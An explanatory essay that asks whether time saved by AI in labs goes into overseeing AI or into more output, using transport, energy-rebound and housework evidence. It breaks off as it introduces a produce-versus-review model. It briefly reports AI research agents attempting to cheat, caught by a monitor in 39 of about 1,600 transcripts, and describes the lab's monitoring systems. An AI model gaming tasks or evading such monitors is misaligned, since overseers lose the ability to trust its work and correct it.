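# Will time saved by AI go into checking AI, or into doing more work?

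## What would it mean for AI to free time for oversight?

AI systems now write most of the code at several of the companies that build them, and they run a growing share of the experiments. Some of this is safety work, which involves finding out how a model behaves and correcting or stopping it when it behaves badly. When AI makes that work faster, the people who used to do it by hand have more time. They could use that time to check AI systems more closely, or to build and study more of them.

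Suppose each of the four researchers on a safety team needs a week to run one experiment, such as training a small model on altered data and testing whether it then deceives users more often. With AI agents writing the code, launching the runs and drawing the graphs, the same experiment takes a day, which frees four days a week for each researcher. The team can use that time to run more experiments, or to check each one more carefully by rereading the code, repeating the run and looking for a more mundane explanation of the result. The researchers can also go home earlier, or management can cut the team to one person or bring the deadline forward, so that a model ships sooner with the same amount of safety work behind it.

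Organisations mix these uses, and different people describe the mix differently. Rao, an executive at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued that higher productivity leaves employees more time for important decisions. TechSpot reported the remark and contrasted it with layoffs at Block, Meta, Amazon and other firms, which had cut tens of thousands of people in the name of streamlining.

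### Hours, items and scrutiny

Oversight means checking what AI systems and their developers do, with the power to correct or stop it. It includes testing, auditing, monitoring and review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. By that standard, a reviewer who approves code she can't understand provides little oversight, however long she spends on it.

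Reviewing hours are the human working time that goes into checking, as opposed to producing. Scope is the amount and range of work an organisation takes on: projects, models, code changes, audits. Scrutiny per item is the checking each piece of work receives, by people and machines together. For the human part, a simple identity holds:

human scrutiny per item = reviewing hours × items' worth of checking done per hour ÷ number of items

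One "item's worth" is whatever the team counts as a full check. Suppose a full check of an experiment takes four hours, so a reviewer completes a quarter of a check per hour. Before AI, each researcher spent 36 hours of a 40-hour week producing one experiment and four hours checking it. The team had 16 reviewing hours for four experiments, so each experiment got one full check (16 × 0.25 ÷ 4 = 1).

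If each researcher now finishes an experiment a day, spending 6.4 hours producing it and 1.6 checking it, the team completes 20 experiments a week and spends 32 hours reviewing them. Each experiment gets 1.6 hours of checking, down from 4, even though total reviewing time has doubled from 10% to 20% of the working week. Judging by total reviewing time alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the team had become more careful.

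The same 160 working hours allow other outcomes:

| What the team does | Experiments a week | Reviewing hours | Full checks per hour | Human scrutiny per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as before AI | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Runs an experiment per person per day | 20 | 32 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Does the same, with tools that double checking speed | 20 | 32 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Keeps the old full check for every experiment | 15 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
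| Doubles both the experiments and the depth of checking | 8 | 64 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

Scrutiny rises only if the product of reviewing hours and checking speed grows by a larger factor than the number of items. In the third row, hours and speed have each doubled, which quadruples their product, but scrutiny still falls because the number of experiments has grown fivefold. In the fourth row, the team can run almost four times as many experiments as before without checking any of them less. The last row leaves about 45 hours a week for rest or other work.

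Absorption is the share of saved time that goes into wider scope instead of closer checking or free time. If the team kept to its old scope of four experiments, the faster tools would save it about 118 hours a week. In the second row, producing the 16 extra experiments takes 102 of those hours, so absorption is about 86%. In the last row, it is about 22%.

The identity is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict what a team will choose. It also gives only an average. In the second row, the team could spend its 32 reviewing hours on a hurried look at all twenty experiments, or on full checks of eight and none of the other twelve. Average scrutiny is 0.4 either way, but coverage, the share of items that receive any real check, differs. It is 100% if the hurried looks are good enough to count and 40% if the team picks eight. Items also don't stay the same size. If AI-written code is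 longer or harder to follow, a full check takes more than four hours and the checking rate drops.

### What there is to check

The "items" depend on the kind of safety work. In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, they are findings. In one study, Anthropic had Claude search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and privacy violations. A method's score was how far it moved a model towards a perfect result on public benchmarks. Someone then has to check whether a high-scoring method has improved the model's behaviour or only its test results.

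In a model evaluation, a developer or an outside group runs a particular model through prepared tasks or conversations and scores what it does. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic used in the same study, simulates long adversarial conversations to see whether a model misbehaves under pressure. Every new model needs its own evaluation, and arguably so does every significant update.

In an audit, someone outside the team checks whether the evidence supports a developer's claims. METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI, has done this for Anthropic's published risk reports. METR (2026) judged that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that the argument relied on. METR was less critical of the August report. In its *Review of the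 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Such audits take skilled people a long time and depend on what the developer lets them see and publish.

A monitor is an AI model that reads the records of other AI agents and passes suspicious cases to people. In the study of ten failures, Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of research agents at work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic also runs monitors across its own operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures, one system inspects agents' actions before they take effect and blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Another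 reads finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer.

### How much AI already does in the laboratories

AI has taken over more of the work in coding than in other fields. The share of Google's new code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and has since reached 75%, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code staff merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Some engineers have stopped writing code altogether, Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*.

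The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It is harder to say how much extra research this produced. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, and the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure, and all of them gave a more than twofold gain. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

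AI now also does some of the research itself. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People still choose most of the research questions and decide which results to trust.

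In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish regular measures of this shift. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people and monitors oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. IT之家 reported that, by Anthropic's count, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means carrying out most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and ran entirely on its own in none of it. Claude models graded tasks that Anthropic had sampled from its internal records, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, though the upward trend is hardly in doubt.

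An outside estimate by METR points the same way. After spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot retrace much of the reasoning.

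### Where people expect the time to go

Anthropic says it is automating alignment research because it expects AI to let safety work keep pace with more capable models. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which AI agents proposed, ran and analysed the studies themselves. Chan and colleagues explain how AI could help safety work keep pace. If AI takes over routine coding and experiments, researchers have more time for oversight. AI agents also leave far more complete records than human colleagues do, and a company can watch them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with staff. Better tools could make each hour of checking more productive, and more capable systems might make fewer errors. In its sketch of a fully automated laboratory, Anthropic expects people to move most of their effort towards oversight and verification.

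Others expect competition and ambition to lead people to put all the time saved into more output. One well-known hypothesis about transport is that people with faster trains and roads still travel for about an hour a day and simply go further. Chan and colleagues note in a footnote that researchers could use the time they gain to advance capabilities, which would increase the need for oversight. Automated researchers also produce more code, experiments and decisions for someone to review. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge of their systems that lets them spot mistakes. Ambition can lead to more work even without competition. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for work that would not otherwise have happened, and that they now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. It also expects companies and governments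 to make hard safety decisions under competitive pressure, unless someone builds a way to coordinate a slowdown.

It is also possible that rules and incentives, rather than faster tools themselves, determine where the saved time goes. With the same tools, the four researchers would end up in the fourth row of the table if their employer required a second person to check each result fully before accepting it, and in the second row if it promoted people by the number of experiments they finished. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish oversight capacity from the oversight an organisation achieves, since a company with ample capacity may still skip checks because of cost or negligence.

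The laboratories themselves are now proposing rules of this kind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers adopt common limits on how capable their models become, and cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Progress in checking would then set the pace of development. Responding for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to collaborate on shared measures, though he sees drawbacks in the one Pachocki favours, which tracks how well a model predicts text before its later training.

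Finding out which expectation is right requires a record of how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues propose that companies collect this with automatic time-tracking and compare the rate of defects in AI-made work under different levels of review. The companies would first have to build the software and decide what it may record about their staff.

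## Did faster transport save people time?

Transport researchers have the kind of records that AI companies are only beginning to collect. Since the 1950s, governments have asked samples of households to log every trip they make in a day or a week, with its start and end times. These travel diaries show how long people spent travelling before and after cars and fast roads made travel faster.

Many researchers have read the diaries as evidence that people travel for about an hour a day on average, whatever their speed, and they call this the travel-time budget. Suppose someone walks at 5 km/h for an hour a day and covers 5 km. In a car averaging 30 km/h, she could cover the same distance in ten minutes, saving 50 minutes. If she still travels for an hour a day, she covers 30 km and saves no time, so absorption is 100%.

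### Zahavi's two budgets

The analyst Yacov Zahavi did more than anyone to establish the idea. Zahavi (1974), in *Traveltime budgets and mobility in urban areas*, compared travel surveys and judged the budget stable at both large and small scales. Five years later he made it the basis of a forecasting model for the American and West German transport ministries. Zahavi (1979), in *The "UMOT" Project*, drew some of his best evidence from two American urban areas, Washington and the Twin Cities of Minneapolis and St Paul, each surveyed twice. These are his figures for people who travelled by car:

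| Area and year | Door-to-door speed (km/h) | Travel time per day (hours) | Distance per day (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington 1955 | 18.8 | 1.09 | 20.5 |
| Washington 1968 | 23.3 | 1.11 | 25.9 |
| Twin Cities 1958 | 21.5 | 1.14 | 24.5 |
| Twin Cities 1970 | 28.5 | 1.13 | 32.3 |

Speeds rose by 24% in Washington and 33% in the Twin Cities, but travel time changed by only about a minute. Distance rose roughly in line with speed.

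Slower travellers did not fit the pattern so well. Washington's bus passengers saw their average speed fall from 10.7 to 10 km/h, and their daily travel time rose from 1.27 to 1.42 hours. In Bogotá, travellers from the poorest households spent about 1.8 hours a day travelling, against about 1.4 in well-off ones. Zahavi therefore never claimed that everyone travels for the same hour. He fitted a straight line to distance and speed:

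distance = a + b × speed

Dividing both sides by speed gives the time spent travelling:

time = b + a ÷ speed

For the two American areas together, *a* was 2.18 km and *b* was 1.03 hours. As speed rises, the last term shrinks and travel time falls towards *b*, which is the source of the famous one-hour figure.

Under the equation, people keep more of the time saved by faster travel than they do under the strict budget. At 5 km/h, the equation implies that a person travels for 88 minutes a day and covers 7.3 km. At 30 km/h, it implies 66 minutes and 33 km. If a traveller who switched to a car at the higher speed still covered only 7.3 km, she would save 73 minutes. Instead she saves 22 and spends the other 51 going further, so extra distance absorbs about 70% of the potential saving. For someone who speeds up from 20 to 30 km/h, the share is about 90%. (The 5 km/h figure extends the line below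 the speeds in the surveys, as Zahavi himself did to reach walking pace.) In his account, people whose travel is slow save part of the time when it gets faster, while people who already travel fast use nearly all of it to go further.

Zahavi had no independent measure of speed, so he calculated it by dividing distance by time. Anyone who travels farther in a given time therefore has a higher calculated speed, and Zahavi acknowledged that this partly guarantees a close fit between distance and speed. The near-constant travel times in the table are better evidence.

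The second budget in the model is money. Households with a car spent about 10–12% of their income on travel in the American and German data, and households without one about 3–5%. Zahavi assumed that people try to cover as much distance as they can, since distance stands for the jobs, shops and friends within reach, and that they stop when either time or money runs out:

total time = car km ÷ car speed + bus km ÷ bus speed

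total cost = car km × car cost per km + bus km × bus cost per km

By Zahavi's figures, a Washington household with an income of $8,000 in 1968 had 2.29 hours and $2.82 a day for travel. A car went at 21 km/h and cost 7.5 cents per km, while a bus went at 10.5 km/h and cost 3.7 cents per km. Using only the car, the household would run out of money after about 38 km. Using only the bus, it would run out of time after 24 km, with most of its money unspent. It could travel farthest by going 34 km by car and 7 km by bus, which would use up both budgets. Zahavi compared such predictions with what households in each income group had done and found the fit satisfactory.

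For people with incomes below about $4,000 a year, money was the only limit on travel that mattered, while for those above about $15,500 it was time. Faster transport alone would have done little for the poorer group, who often could not afford the bus. So even in the theory's original form, people use saved time to travel farther only if they can afford the extra distance.

### The hour as an instinct

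In *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior* (1994), Cesare Marchetti, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, proposed a broader explanation for Zahavi's hour. He argued that people are territorial animals who want as large a range as possible but are exposed to danger whenever they leave home. He saw an hour of travel a day as the compromise, and thought it held across cultures and centuries.

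Someone who walks at 5 km/h and must be home within an hour can get 2.5 km away, which gives a territory of about 20 square km. Marchetti found that the land around Greek villages averages slightly more than that. He also claimed that no large walled city before 1800, from Rome to Persepolis, was more than 5 km across.

Faster transport should then enlarge cities in proportion, and he used Berlin to show it. In 1800 the city had a radius of 2.5 km, and people travelled on foot or by coach. It spread as horse trams arrived from 1860, electric trams from 1905, underground trains from 1925 and cars from about 1950. By the time he wrote, the radius was about 20 km, the distance a car averaging 40 km/h covers in half an hour. An eightfold rise in speed had multiplied the radius by eight and the area within reach by about 64.

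This is suggestive, but it is evidence about the size of ancient cities, and no travel diaries show how long their residents spent travelling. The cost of building walls and the difficulty of feeding a large population could also have kept those cities small. Some of the support for the instinct is even weaker. Marchetti mentions that prisoners serving life sentences walk outdoors for an hour a day although they have nowhere to go, but prison rules commonly set that hour. His paper is best read as an extension of Zahavi's average that adds little to the case that the average is constant.

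### What British road-building bought

Britain's National Travel Survey, one of the longest series of travel diaries, has reported average travel time since 1972/73. By the mid-2000s, it collected seven-day diaries from about 20,000 people. In *The Myth of Travel Time Saving*, Metz (2008) used the survey to criticize how governments justify new roads. Time savings made up about 80% of the monetary benefits that officials claimed for major British schemes. Yet over 30 years, average travel time had stayed close to 385 hours per person per year, just over an hour a day, while car ownership had more than doubled and the distance people travelled had risen by 60%. The number of trips had hardly changed, so people were making longer journeys for the same purposes.

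Metz asked what had happened to the hours that some £100 billion of road spending over 20 years should have saved. He could find no study that had measured whether a new road gave its users more time for other things. A well-designed diary survey could have detected this, because saving five minutes each way on a commute cuts a year's travel time by roughly a tenth. He concluded that time savings are real but short-lived. Drivers try a new road because it is quicker, and over the following years they use the saved time to travel to jobs, homes or supermarkets further away.

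A defender of the roads could reply that travel time would have risen without them. Metz answered that annual road spending had varied between £3.5 billion and £6.4 billion with no visible effect on travel time. That is a fairly weak answer, because even a year of high spending adds little to a national network. Travel time also showed a small upward trend after statisticians reweighted the data from 1995 onwards to correct for missing responses, and Metz changed his description of it from "invariant" to relatively conserved.

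People can gain from faster transport even if they use the saved time to travel further. They could have kept the time, so the extra reach was presumably worth at least as much to them. This is Hoffmann's central argument in *Travel time gains VS time constancy* (2023). He accepts that total travel time has stayed roughly constant but denies that faster transport therefore brings no benefit. In his model, two towns make similar products, and high transport costs limit each producer to its own town. A better road lets the cheaper producer sell in both towns, grow and lower its costs further. Consumers in both towns pay less, though the other producer may close and its workers may have to move. Hoffmann adds that the extra traffic has environmental costs that standard appraisals largely leave out.

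Metz makes a similar point about safety. He cites Amundsen and Elvik's evaluation of nine new urban main roads, in which the accident rate per kilometre driven fell by 18% but traffic grew by 16%, so the expected number of accidents barely changed.

The growth in distance eventually stopped. Later rounds of the National Travel Survey, which now covers only England, recorded about 7,200 miles per person in 2002 and about 6,500 in 2019. Average travel time stayed near an hour a day, so average speed must have fallen. The travel-time budget predicts the same result once roads become more congested and speeds stop rising. The fall in distance therefore doesn't show that people had reached all the places they wanted to reach. To show that, the survey would have to find people travelling faster and for less time.

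### How constant is the hour?

The United States may be such a case. *Travel time peaked in the 1990s, new research shows* (McCahill, 2018) reports time-use surveys in which Americans' travel fell from more than ten hours a week (about 86 minutes a day) in the early 1990s to less than eight and a half (about 73 minutes a day), below the 1975 level. Changes in the population and in leisure travel were among the main reasons. However, a different series of American surveys, cited by Metz, shows daily travel time per person rising by about two minutes each year from 1983 to 2001, which conflicts with the fall in the first series during the 1990s.

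Studies of travel time often conflict. *TTB or not TTB, that is the question* (Mokhtarian and Chen, 2004) reviewed more than two dozen studies and concluded that travel time is not constant, except perhaps at the most aggregate level. Travel time grew between 1970 and 2000 in the Kyoto–Osaka–Kobe region, and between the 1970s and 1990s in three of France's four largest metropolitan areas. Around San Francisco it rose from 1965 to 1981 and then fell. In the United States as a whole it stayed the same from 1954 to 1990, which suggests that national averages can hide opposite changes in different cities.

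Researchers also interpret the same numbers differently. A twelve-country survey from the 1960s, which helped establish the idea of a travel-time budget, found average travel times of between 39 and 90 minutes a day. Its researchers thought this range was remarkably narrow, given how much faster people moved in the richer countries. Mokhtarian and Chen point out that the highest figure is more than twice the lowest. Both descriptions are accurate, because travel time varies a lot but much less than travel distance does.

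Travel time may look constant partly because of how researchers average it. Zahavi averaged only over "travellers", people who had made at least one motorised trip on the survey day, because the average per traveller was stable and the average per person was not. Other researchers found a stable average per person. Suppose 80 out of every 100 people travel on a given day, for 75 minutes each. The average is 75 minutes per traveller and 60 per person. If ten more people start to travel for 75 minutes, the average per traveller stays the same, but the average per person rises to 67.5. Mokhtarian and Chen object that Zahavi had no prior reason to prefer one measure and seems to have kept the one that fitted his theory. Surveys that leave out walking cause a similar problem. Walking made up 30–40% of British travel time in the 1970s, so a person who switches from walking to driving can appear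 to travel more.

Individuals do not all travel for an hour a day. People with jobs travel for longer than people without, and the middle-aged for longer than the young and the old. *Travel time expenditures and travel time budgets* (Stopher and Zhang, 2011) analysed GPS records from 72 people who had carried a device for about four weeks. The average was 53.6 minutes a day, close to what the budget predicts, but personal averages ranged from 14 to 137 minutes. For about 90% of the group, each person's weekday average was fairly steady from one fortnight to the next.

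Stopher and Zhang took this as a sign that individuals may have their own travel time budgets, but it is weak evidence for that. They compared weeks one and two with weeks two and three, and then with weeks three and four, so neighbouring fortnights shared half their data. They also had to guess whether people had stayed at home or forgotten the device on 676 days without recorded trips. More importantly, nothing in the study made anyone's travel faster. A person who drives the same route to the same office for a month will have a steady travel time whether or not she has a budget. To distinguish a budget from a routine, a study would have to change people's travel speed and check whether their travel time returned to its earlier level.

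The Twin Cities, where Zahavi found some of his best evidence, now have a record long enough to test his claim over half a century. Levinson (2026), in *Trends in Twin Cities Travel Behavior, 1970–2023*, recovered the 1970 survey from archives and put it on the same footing as later ones. His figures for adults on days when they worked, in minutes per day, are:

| Year | Travel | Work away from home | Work at home | Total work |
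|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 70.5 | 419.6 | not recorded | 419.6 |
| 1990 | 84.0 | 485.2 | not recorded | 485.2 |
| 2000 | 89.5 | 476.9 | 3.9 | 480.7 |
| 2010 | 83.5 | 427.6 | not recorded | 427.6 |
| 2019 | 90.7 | 390.4 | 110.5 | 500.9 |
| 2021 | 58.1 | 266.1 | 258.3 | 524.4 |
| 2023 | 54.4 | 222.7 | 291.1 | 513.7 |

Between 1970 and 2019, travel time on working days rose by 20 minutes, or 29%. The region's population grew, its suburbs spread, and the typical worker came to live much further from the two city centres. The average morning commute for people driving alone rose from 20.6 to 27 minutes. Survey methods changed a lot over the period, from home interviews to a smartphone app, so small differences mean little. A 29% rise is harder to attribute to changes in method, so the stability Zahavi saw between 1958 and 1970 did not last for the region's workers.

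### Why new roads fill up

Widening a congested road can also fail to save time for a reason unrelated to a daily travel-time budget. Driving on the road becomes quicker, which attracts new traffic that slows it down again. Economists call this extra use induced demand. Under the travel-time budget, people keep their higher speed and use it to go further, whereas induced demand on a congested road eliminates the higher speed, so even a driver who never changed her habits loses the time she had saved to the added traffic.

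In practice the two overlap, since some of the new traffic comes from people making longer trips. An official British inquiry in 1994, which Metz cites, concluded that people might use about half the time saved by higher speeds for more travel in the short term, and a high proportion, perhaps all of it, in the longer term. Forecasters often assumed much less. They expected the Newbury bypass to generate at most 10% extra traffic, but five years after it opened, evaluators found up to twice the flows predicted before construction.

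The effect is hard to measure because planners build roads where they expect traffic to grow, so a city may have added lanes because more cars were coming. Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner addressed this in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), a study of 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They looked for influences on where interstates were built that had nothing to do with recent demand for driving, and used a 1947 highway plan, the 1898 railway network and the routes of early exploring expeditions. These isolate the effect of the roads, provided that they don't affect today's traffic in some other way after allowing for population and geography.

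Duranton and Turner estimated that 10% more lane-kilometres of interstate lead to about 10.3% more vehicle-kilometres driven on interstates. Traffic per lane and congestion therefore return to roughly their earlier levels. The extra driving came from existing residents, commercial traffic and people who moved to the area. Little of it came from other roads nearby.

Later work has mostly supported a figure near this one. Kent Hymel's *If you build it, they will drive* (2019), which used data on American states, found that driving increased by between 8.9% and 10.6% for every 10% of added capacity. Wen-Tai Hsu and Hongliang Zhang (2014) found an even stronger response on Japanese expressways. A prominent earlier study by Robert Cervero (2003) gave a lower estimate. He followed 24 freeway projects in California and tried to separate the traffic that new lanes cause from the growth that would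 have come anyway. In the long run, he found about 3.9% more traffic for 10% more lanes. Even at that rate, new traffic would use up part of the benefit, though drivers would still have a lasting gain.

The proportional result is also limited to busy urban highways with free entry, where many people stay away just because the road is slow. Congestion keeps nobody off an empty country road, and where a city charges for entry, the charge also deters some drivers.

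### When the commute disappears

Many people did save time when working from home removed their commute. In the Twin Cities, travel on working days fell from 90.7 minutes in 2019 to 54.4 in 2023. People had not made up the lost commute with other trips, as they would have if they kept to a fixed daily travel time. They may still make up part of it, since moving further from the office takes longer than changing a daily routine.

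Not all of the 36-minute fall comes from missing commutes. Levinson also reports that travel by adults without jobs, who had no commute to lose, fell by 21 minutes over the same four years. Either the pandemic changed habits well beyond commuting, or the newer surveys record fewer of the trips people make, or both.

Some of this time may have gone into work. In the same data, total work, including work at home, rose by about 13 minutes a day between 2019 and 2023, equivalent to 35% of the fall in travel time. But these are averages for two different groups of people, so we can't tell from them whether anyone spent their former commuting time working.

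For *Time Savings When Working from Home* (2023), Cevat Giray Aksoy, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used surveys of workers in 27 countries. A day working from home saved the average respondent 72 minutes of commuting. People said they gave about 40% of the saved time (29 minutes) to their jobs, 34% (24 minutes) to leisure and 11% (8 minutes) to caring for children or others. Those who lived with children spent a larger share of the saved time on care.

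These are people's own estimates of how they spent the time, and those who like to think of themselves as hard-working may have overstated how much they worked. Still, the split is informative because nobody had told them how to use the time. They spent the largest share working for their employer, but more than half on other things.

The transport record supports the view that saved time tends, on average, to go into more travel, with known exceptions, but it gives no fixed rate that can be applied to other kinds of work. The British inquiry's estimates alone range from about half of the saved time being used up this way to all of it, depending on how long one waits before measuring, which is a reason to distrust early measurements. A driver on a new road gains time at first and loses it over several years as she and others change where they live, work and shop. A team with a new, faster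 tool may likewise look less busy in its first months than it will once managers have planned the next year's projects around the tool.

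## When does doing a task faster lead to more of it?

When a tool speeds up a task, the hours people spend on it can fall or rise, depending on how much more of the task they want done once each unit takes less time. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand, ε. Here, ε is the percentage by which the amount done rises when the time each unit takes falls by 1%.

Suppose an office writes ten reports a week at four hours each, and a new tool cuts the time to one hour. If speed rises by a factor *a* and the elasticity is constant, the number of reports rises by a factor of a^ε. Each report takes 1/a of the old time, so total hours change by the product of the two:

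hours after ÷ hours before = a^ε × 1/a = a^(ε−1)

For the office, *a* is 4. If it kept to ten reports, it would save 30 of its 40 hours. Absorption is the share of those 30 hours that it spends on extra reports.

| Elasticity ε | Reports a week | Hours a week | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 33% |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 80 | 80 | 233% |

If the elasticity is below 1, the office saves time. If it is exactly 1, the office works the same hours as before, just as travel time stays constant when people travel faster but go proportionally farther. If it is above 1, the amount of work grows by a larger proportion than speed, so the office has to hire people. Zahavi's fitted line for American drivers implies an elasticity of about 0.93 at 30 km/h and 0.7 at walking pace.

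For a speedup of a few per cent, absorption is roughly equal to ε. For large speedups the two can differ, as in the table, where an elasticity of 0.5 goes with an absorption of only a third. So an elasticity estimated from small improvements is, on its own, a poor guide to how much of a large saving people will keep.

### Coal, iron and the rebound effect

Energy economists have argued about the same formula for decades. They use the term "rebound effect" for the part of an efficiency saving that is lost because people use more. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, show that when efficiency rises by 1%, energy use changes by (ε − 1)%, where ε is the elasticity of demand for what the energy does, such as moving a car. If ε for driving is 0.1, a 10% gain in fuel efficiency cuts fuel use by about 9%, because extra driving cancels a tenth of the expected saving. If ε is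 above 1, fuel use rises, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox.

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's coal use. He called the hope that they would make the coal last longer "wholly a confusion of ideas". If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron falls, customers buy more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. In Scotland, ironmakers had cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third, and their total coal use had risen tenfold.

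Those two figures mean that Scottish iron output grew about thirtyfold or more. If cheaper smelting had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would have been about 3. But Britain was also building railways and iron ships, and its population was growing, so demand for iron would have grown somewhat anyway. The Scottish case shows that efficiency failed to hold coal use down, but it is much weaker evidence that efficiency drove coal use up.

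Jevons excluded coal for heating homes, about a third of the total, from his rule. He expected most of what households saved to stay in the ground for later generations. A family has only so many rooms to heat, whereas an ironworks can look for new customers when its costs fall. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell similarly point out that people have little use for more heating once a room is above about 22°C, and that rebound is larger among poorer households, who are further from having all the warmth they want. An AI laboratory whose staff have more ideas than they can pursue looks more like the ironworks.

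Jevons thought labour followed the same pattern as coal. His example was the seamstress, who he believed had often earned more since the sewing machine arrived. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport describes the current version of this argument, which is about programmers. If one programmer can do the work of five, companies might dismiss 80% of their programmers, or software might become so cheap that many more organisations pay for their own. In the formula, the first outcome requires an elasticity of 0, and programmers keep all their jobs if the elasticity is at least 1.

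Modern evidence on energy mostly falls between the two. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of whole economies in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* and concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings, which still leaves some saving. This includes indirect effects, such as a family spending its heating savings on a holiday abroad.

Dimitropoulos and Sorrell point out that energy is only part of what a service costs, so if an efficient boiler is expensive to buy, people have less reason to use more heat. The same applies to time. An AI experiment uses computing power as well as a researcher's hours. If the hours are half the cost, making the researcher four times faster cuts the total by 37.5% rather than 75%, so demand grows less than it would if hours were the only cost.

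The other complication is that people may adopt a tool because they already expect to do more, just as planners build new roads where they already expect traffic. Someone who expects to drive a lot has more reason to buy an economical car, and a team that already plans to double its output may be the first to adopt AI tools. Comparing that team with a less ambitious one would overstate how much extra work the tools caused.

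### What happened to housework

Housework is a useful test because no customer or employer sets the amount. Between 1920 and 1960, American homes acquired washing machines, vacuum cleaners, refrigerators and gas or electric ranges. Yet the sociologist Joann Vanek reported in *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974) that women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as their counterparts had 50 years earlier. Only women with paid jobs spent less.

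*Less Work For Mother?*, an article by the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan in Invention & Technology, reports that the average time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964, although people no longer scrubbed clothes on washboards. The time saved went into washing more. Men had given up detachable collars and cuffs, so someone had to wash the whole shirt. Housewives changed two sheets a week instead of one, and teenagers changed their underwear every day. By the 1980s, Cowan wrote, the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. A tenfold increase in laundry with no fall in hours would put the elasticity close to 1, though the figures for weight and hours cover different years.

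Some of the extra laundry was work that families had previously paid others to do, rather than new demand. Many had hired a laundress or used a commercial laundry until they owned a machine. The number of domestic servants also fell, from 98.9 per thousand people in 1900 to 58 in 1920. A housewife who took over a servant's work with a vacuum cleaner spent more hours cleaning, even if the household as a whole spent fewer. To measure how a tool affects one group's hours, we therefore need to know who did the work before.

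Later research has overturned Vanek's main finding, at least for the rural women whose diaries she relied on. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, compared the surviving original diaries from 1924–1932 with modern ones. Time spent cooking and cleaning had fallen continuously, and increases in childcare and shopping offset only part of the fall. Changes in family size and paid work explained little of the decline. Most of it came from changes in behaviour, which Gershuny and Harms attribute partly to labour-saving appliances.

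The economist Valerie Ramey (2009) found in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* that housework by women of prime working age fell by about 18 hours a week between 1900 and 2005, while men's rose by 13. The average for the whole population rose slightly, so it doesn't show the time women gained.

The elasticity was therefore probably below 1 for cooking and cleaning, but it may have been close to 1 for laundry. The formula, however, treats all extra cleaning alike. A family that bought a vacuum cleaner might move to a larger house with more carpet, or it might clean the same rug every week instead of beating it twice a year. Both add hours of vacuuming, but only the weekly cleaning makes the rug cleaner. Separating more output from more care requires a model with two activities.

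### Dividing a day between producing and checking

Suppose a team divides a fixed working day between producing, which takes t_p hours, and reviewing, which takes t_r hours. Its output Q and its total scrutiny S are

Q = a × t_p

S = b × t_r

*a* is the speed of producing and *b* is the speed of checking. Both are 1 before AI. Scrutiny per unit of output is S/Q.

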